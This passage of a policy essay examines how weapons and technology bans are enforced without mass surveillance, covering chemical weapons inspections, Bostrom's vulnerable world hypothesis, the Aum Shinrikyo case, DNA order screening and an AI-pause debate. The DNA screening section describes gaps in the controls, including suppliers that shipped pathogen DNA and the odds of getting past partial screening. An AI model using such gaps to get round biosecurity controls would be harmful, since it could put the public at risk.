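A treaty can oblige a government to admit inspectors, but the US Constitution protects people and companies from unreasonable searches. The 1998 law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore lets the owner of an American plant refuse entry. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government must ask a judge for an administrative warrant, for example by showing that the OPCW chose the plant by neutral criteria. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause. An FBI agent accompanies the inspectors, but officials who enforce environmental or workplace safety laws may not, so the visit can't become a general search for offences.

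The Senate added limits that protect the state more than the citizen. Chayes (2006) recounts in *Security in an Age of Anxiety* that Senator Jesse Helms insisted on 28 conditions. One lets the United States refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds, although the Convention gives members no right of refusal. Another forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. Chayes, a former under secretary of the US Air Force, says that the rule on samples caused serious problems and that both conditions set a bad example for other members.

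The warrant rules are easier to defend because they let the United States belong to one of the most intrusive arms treaties ever written without giving up its ordinary protection against searches. They might delay an inspection, though, and a judge could refuse a warrant for a challenge inspection if the evidence seemed too thin.

### Who was watched

The numbers in the table are rough estimates unless marked "count". They cover people whom the regime, or national rules closely tied to it, singled out for checks or records.

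| Regime | Who was watched | How many people | What consent they gave | What secret intelligence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Staff of nuclear plants; exporters and their customers | 300,000 to 500,000 plant workers worldwide; number of traders unknown | Workers took the job; traders applied for a licence | Exposed Khan's network; missed most of Iraq's programme before 1991 and wrongly reported a revived one in 2003 |
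| Chemical Weapons Convention | Managers and staff whom inspectors meet at chemical plants | 1,000 to 3,000 a year, at about 200 inspections (count, 2024) | Companies must declare plants by law; American owners can demand a warrant | Raised suspicions about undeclared weapons, as in Syria |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nobody under the treaty itself; under American law, people with access to listed germs and toxins | About 8,000 in the United States | They chose the work and applied for approval | Defectors supplied most of what outsiders knew about Biopreparat |
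| Recombinant DNA guidelines | Scientists at institutions with NIH money for such work | 10,000 to 50,000 by the early 1980s | Their institutions accepted the money | No known contribution |
| Bans on reproductive cloning | Staff of licensed clinics; in Britain, also patients on the treatment register | A few thousand British staff; several hundred thousand patients since 1991 | Staff chose the work and patients the treatment | No known contribution; a journalist exposed He Jiankui |

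The largest groups that controls reached are nuclear workers and British fertility patients, and the patients are on a register that exists mainly for other reasons. Even 500,000 nuclear workers would be about one in 16,000 people worldwide.

The column on intelligence is the least certain. Agencies rarely reveal how they got a lead, and some leads may have come from bulk interception of communications. If so, these regimes benefited from mass surveillance that governments conducted for other purposes. The cases whose sources are best known, such as Pasechnik's defection and the informants inside Khan's network, depended on people who knew the secret and decided to reveal it.

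## Technologies and actors that these methods would miss

Enforcers could leave most people alone because the banned technologies usually needed rare materials, large sites or a government's budget. Someone who argues that restraint requires totalitarianism can therefore accept every past success and reply that the technologies happened to be easy to monitor. Inspectors could track plutonium because it is hard to make, but they will have no comparable material to track if the next dangerous technology needs only common supplies.

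Controls on rare materials and large sites suit nuclear weapons best. Recombinant DNA work and cloning need neither, and the rules on both relied on people wanting grants, publications or licences. Someone who wanted none of these could have ignored the rules.

Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, found a similar pattern in a wider set of bans. Bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides and enforces. They tend to fail against what he calls "lightweight" technologies, which people can develop cheaply in places that are hard to monitor. In the 1990s, the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption, but anyone could copy the code. Decades of drug laws have drastically reduced scientific research on illegal drugs, because researchers work openly and want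 to obey the law, but drug dealers are already breaking it and drug use remains widespread.

Sandberg also describes online gambling, a lightweight technology that did have a chokepoint. A 2006 American law stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites. Some gamblers got around it, but it prevented a large American market from growing, and nobody had to watch people at their home computers. Blocking payments works on businesses that need to be paid, but it would do little against someone who wants to kill people and already has enough money.

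### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep this secret. But to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the idea. If the government had closed physics departments, some of the expelled students would have guessed the reason. Controlling the materials would also have failed, because nobody could remove all the glass, metal and batteries from the economy, so the weapon would have had no chokepoint. After explosions in a few cities, Bostrom expects, governments would turn to paid informers, frequent raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring.

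His general hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every small group from breaking the law, no global authority can settle the gravest conflicts between states, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group. In a world of 8 billion, that is at least

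8,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 8,000 people

If 8,000 people were each able and willing to destroy a city, 80 cities would be destroyed even if police stopped 99% of them. The threat of prison would not deter these people, because they do not mind being punished. No government could accept such losses, whereas Nitze could accept a few hidden missiles because they would not have changed the military balance.

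Bostrom therefore thinks that such a technology would require extreme preventive policing. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. At his illustrative price of $140 per person, the system would cost a little over $1 trillion a year. He adds that governments might have to build it before the technology appeared, because a dangerous discovery could spread within days.

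He does not say that governments should build it, and he deliberately leaves out most of the arguments against doing so. He also says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The thought experiment refutes the claim that targeted monitoring could enforce every conceivable ban, but it doesn't show that any real technology resembles easy nukes.

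How easy a technology would have to be to make before it threatened civilisation depends on how much harm a single success could do. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build a small nuclear device, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. If the same team could instead make a germ that would kill billions from one release, he expects somebody would probably destroy civilisation within a few years. Biology is the most worrying field because a germ can spread by itself.

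### What the critics answer

One reply is that very few people want mass destruction for its own sake, and those who do are often bad at organising it. In the easy-nukes story this makes no difference, because any of them could succeed alone. Real weapons also require skill, helpers and supplies, and each requirement reduces the number of people who could carry out an attack and gives the police something to detect.

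False alarms are another problem. A worldwide system that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of people would flag 8 million, or about 1,000 for every member of Bostrom's residual. An officer would check each alarm before anyone went to prison, so most might lead only to questioning. But Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

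He acknowledges that governments could also use the system to stay in power, and that better surveillance at home might make conflicts between states worse. That is a serious limitation, since governments have been the worst violators of the weapons treaties.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that Bostrom treats invention as a lottery. He proposes mapping possible technologies in advance so that governments can identify dangerous lines of research and steer away from them. This would be much less intrusive than watching everyone. But a good map of undiscovered weapons would also help someone who wanted to build one, and its makers would face Szilard's problem of warning people without instructing them.

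Ćirković also argues that totalitarianism creates some of the people whom surveillance is supposed to stop. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The idea is plausible, though a novel is weak evidence for it. If it is right, a surveillance state would have to catch more plotters than a free society would. But such people also appear in free societies, as they did in Japan in the 1990s.

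### What the Japanese police knew about Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a religious group whose leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted a war that would end the world. It had plenty of money and about 10,000 followers in Japan, including chemists and doctors. Bostrom notes that it sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands.

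At the time of the attack, the Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force, and Japan did not pass a law specifically against making sarin until the following month. But murder and kidnapping were already crimes, and the police had received many warnings.

| Date | Warning | What the authorities did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1989 | A lawyer working against Aum vanished with his wife and baby son, and an Aum badge lay in their flat | Treated the family as missing; Aum members had killed all three |
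| Summer 1993 | Neighbours of an Aum building in Tokyo complained of a foul smell, which came from a failed attempt to spread anthrax | Made enquiries but did not uncover the attempt |
| June 1994 | Sarin killed seven people in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges hearing a case against Aum | Suspected a local man who had called for help |
| July to November 1994 | Neighbours of Aum's main compound complained of fumes, and a police laboratory then found traces of sarin in the soil | Did not raid the compound |
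| February 1995 | Aum members kidnapped a man whose sister had fled the group | Planned a raid for 22 March, two days after the subway attack |

The police held back partly because Aum was a registered religion and they feared accusations of persecuting it. Each prefecture also had its own police force, so no single force was responsible for putting the evidence together. On 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported the soil findings, and Aum hurriedly destroyed most of its sarin. The group had to make a new batch for the subway attack, and because that batch was impure, it probably killed fewer people. Since a newspaper report alone disrupted Aum this much, a raid in November would probably have prevented the attack.

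Mass surveillance might have produced more evidence, but the police were already failing to act on what they had. They needed to investigate a family's murder, search a compound with sarin in its soil and ask why Aum, a religious group, was buying chemicals in industrial amounts. Japan later adopted such targeted monitoring in a 1999 law that lets officials inspect the premises of groups that have committed indiscriminate mass murder. Officials have used the law on Aum's successors.

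The Aum case is less reassuring about smaller groups. Aum had a compound, front companies and angry neighbours, and it had killed people before. A careful group of five might give no such warnings. But Aum failed repeatedly with biological weapons despite its money and scientists, so in the 1990s a group of five would probably have failed too. Whether such a group would still fail depends largely on how easily it can now obtain what Aum lacked.

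### Screening orders for DNA

Anyone who wanted to copy the horsepox experiment would need the DNA, and most laboratories order long pieces of DNA from specialised companies. These companies are a chokepoint that biology did not have in the 1970s.

A company that screens its DNA orders checks both the sequence and the customer. Its software compares each requested sequence with the genes of dangerous germs and toxins. If it finds a close match, a staff biologist works out whether the sequence is harmful or only resembles something harmful, since dangerous germs share many genes with harmless relatives. The company may also ask what the DNA is for, whether the customer works at a real laboratory, and whether that laboratory has permission to handle the germ. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company can refuse the order and tell the authorities.

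The companies check every order, whether or not it looks suspicious, but the checks affect only people who buy synthetic DNA, most of whom work for universities and drug companies. Some of the screening software encrypts the sequences so that customers do not have to reveal valuable research to whoever runs the service.

In 2006 a reporter for the *Guardian* had a short piece of smallpox DNA sent to a residential address in London. In 2009 several large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on common checks for orders. The consortium says its members have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. But the checks are imperfect, and suppliers outside the consortium may not screen at all. When Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested 38 suppliers with disguised orders in 2023, 36 of them sent pieces of the 1918 influenza virus.

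Partial coverage is much weaker than it sounds. Suppose that four suppliers in five screen perfectly, and that a buyer tries five suppliers at random. The chance that at least one of them does not screen is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

The buyer would be less likely to succeed if each refusal led to a police visit, or if suppliers warned one another. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group already tell one another about refusals, but DNA companies have had no general duty to do so.

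At the start of 2026, screening was still mostly voluntary. In 2024, the Biden administration had issued a framework requiring scientists spending federal money to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, days after this requirement was due to take effect, President Trump's order on gain-of-function research gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and they missed the deadline. Even the original version did not cover private buyers who took no federal money. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a law to make screening compulsory in the European Union, but the European Parliament and the member governments still had to approve it. Britain had only voluntary guidance.

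Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make DNA, which could let them produce it without the companies' knowledge. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored providers should make DNA for everyone, so that individuals do not need their own machines. This resembles the Acheson-Lilienthal plan for uranium but would be much easier to start, because a few large companies already make much of the DNA. It would not cover germs that someone collects from nature or steals from a laboratory. It would also work best against dangers that biologists already know about, since software can only detect what it has been programmed to find.

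### Inspections that reveal too much

Even when a technology has a chokepoint, governments may refuse to let anyone inspect it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) build a general theory on the conflict they found in Iraq, where inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also threatened the government's security.

In their mathematical model, a government keeps to a deal if cheating would cost it at least as much, on average, as it would gain. Suppose that a secret weapons effort costs 0.5 points and has a 10% chance of success in each period. Success is worth 60 points more than being caught, so the expected gain is 0.1 × 60 − 0.5 = 5.5 points. Keeping to the deal brings a reward worth 10 points, which the government loses if inspectors catch it or if it succeeds, because a finished weapon reveals itself. If *p* is the chance that inspectors detect an effort that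 has not yet succeeded, the deal holds when

10 × (0.1 + 0.9*p*) ≥ 5.5, so *p* ≥ 50%

Inspections must therefore catch at least half of such efforts. A deal is possible if the government can safely allow inspections that catch 70%, but not if inspections that catch more than 30% would expose its air defences. These numbers are invented to illustrate how both governments can want a deal and still be unable to make one. In the model, a deal is always possible if inspections reveal nothing else of military use, however tempting it is to cheat.

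The theory explains why it is easier to ban the production of bomb material than the assembly of bombs. Reactors and enrichment plants are large and few, but a government could assemble a bomb at any of its many military bases, and it would not want foreigners to inspect them. The theory also fits arms control between the world wars. Britain resisted inspections of its forces because they might reveal weaknesses, while France would not accept general limits on arms without inspections. The great powers did agree to limit battleships, which spies could monitor without inspections.

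Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, later asked which technologies make this conflict worst. They compared 24 weapons technologies on two measures. One is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors need to look. The other is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets a close look could expose. The conflict is worst in what they call the "dead zone", where the uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widely used, so inspectors need to look closely but could expose many unrelated secrets by doing so.

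A technology can move between these categories. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree to freeze their missile forces, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in underground silos while space rockets still launched from large open pads, and American negotiators then stopped demanding inspections.

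The two theories are about rival governments, so they apply only loosely to the last two rows of this table.

| Regime | Telling forbidden work from permitted work | What close inspection could expose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Hard, because the same plants can make reactor fuel and bomb material | Little outside the nuclear industry | Intrusive inspections |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Hard, because ordinary factories can make weapons ingredients | Trade secrets across a large industry, but few military ones | Inspections with managed access |
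| Biological Weapons Convention | Very hard, as Biopreparat's real medicines showed | Trade secrets and gaps in defences against germs | No inspections |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines | Hard for a stranger, easier for a colleague who reads the plan | Unpublished research | Review by local committees |
| Bans on reproductive cloning | Hard in the dish, clear once a doctor implants the embryo | Patients' medical records | Licensing where it exists, and criminal law |

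The theories account well for the three weapons treaties, and they suggest that the lack of biological inspectors is not just the result of American stubbornness in 2001. But technology alone does not determine whether rivals try an agreement. Vaynman argues in a later book that political change inside a country, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make rivals uncertain enough about each other to try one. The bottom two rows also suggest a way round the problem. A biologist may let a colleague read a plan that she would never show to a competitor, but governments rarely have such a colleague.

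### How long a ban can last

A ban that works for decades may still fail later, as knowledge spreads and equipment gets cheaper. In 2023, people who wanted to stop or slow the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) argued about this with people who did not. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, by Jeffrey Heninger, quotes two of the sceptics. Matthew Barnett thought an indefinite ban would probably need "a worldwide police state" to keep it from eventually failing. Nora Belrose feared that the global government needed to enforce a ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. They worried mainly that research would move to countries with looser rules, and that better algorithms would one day let someone build a dangerous system on a personal computer.

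Heninger replied that regulation has often stopped progress in one industry while the rest of society carried on as before. His main example is American nuclear power, where no plant that began construction after 1978 came into service until 2023. This did not require a police state. He also argued that innovation depends on skilled people, capital and stable laws, which tend to cluster in a few places and do not simply move abroad when a government intervenes. He pointed out that the leading AI systems needed a lot of expensive computing hardware, which is easy to track, and that only one or a few companies could carry out some stages of its production. He accepted that better algorithms might reduce the need for hardware, but expected algorithms to improve much more slowly under a long ban because money and talent would go elsewhere.

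The hardware argument is only as strong as the chokepoint it relies on. Heninger's examples are less convincing on this question. A nuclear power station is far from a lightweight technology, and high costs and weak demand for electricity also discouraged utilities from building more. His case is strongest against the claim that a ban must disrupt all of society from the start.

Barnett and Heninger disagree less about the next fifty years than the quotations suggest. According to AI Impacts, Barnett accepted that existing institutions might hold back AI research for about fifty years, but thought a 1,000-year ban would need something more drastic. Heninger admitted that most of his evidence came from pauses of around fifty years and that there was much less evidence for pauses of 1,000 years.

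Small annual risks add up over such a period. If a ban has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 61% chance of lasting 50 years but only a 0.004% chance of lasting 1,000. For an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, the annual risk must be no more than about 0.07%. Heninger doubted that a police state could keep the risk that low any better than ordinary regulation could, because either would have to persuade each new generation to keep the ban going. The Soviet Union relied heavily on its secret police and lasted 69 years. Barnett's side could answer that the Soviet Union did not have modern surveillance, which might let a future police state last much longer.
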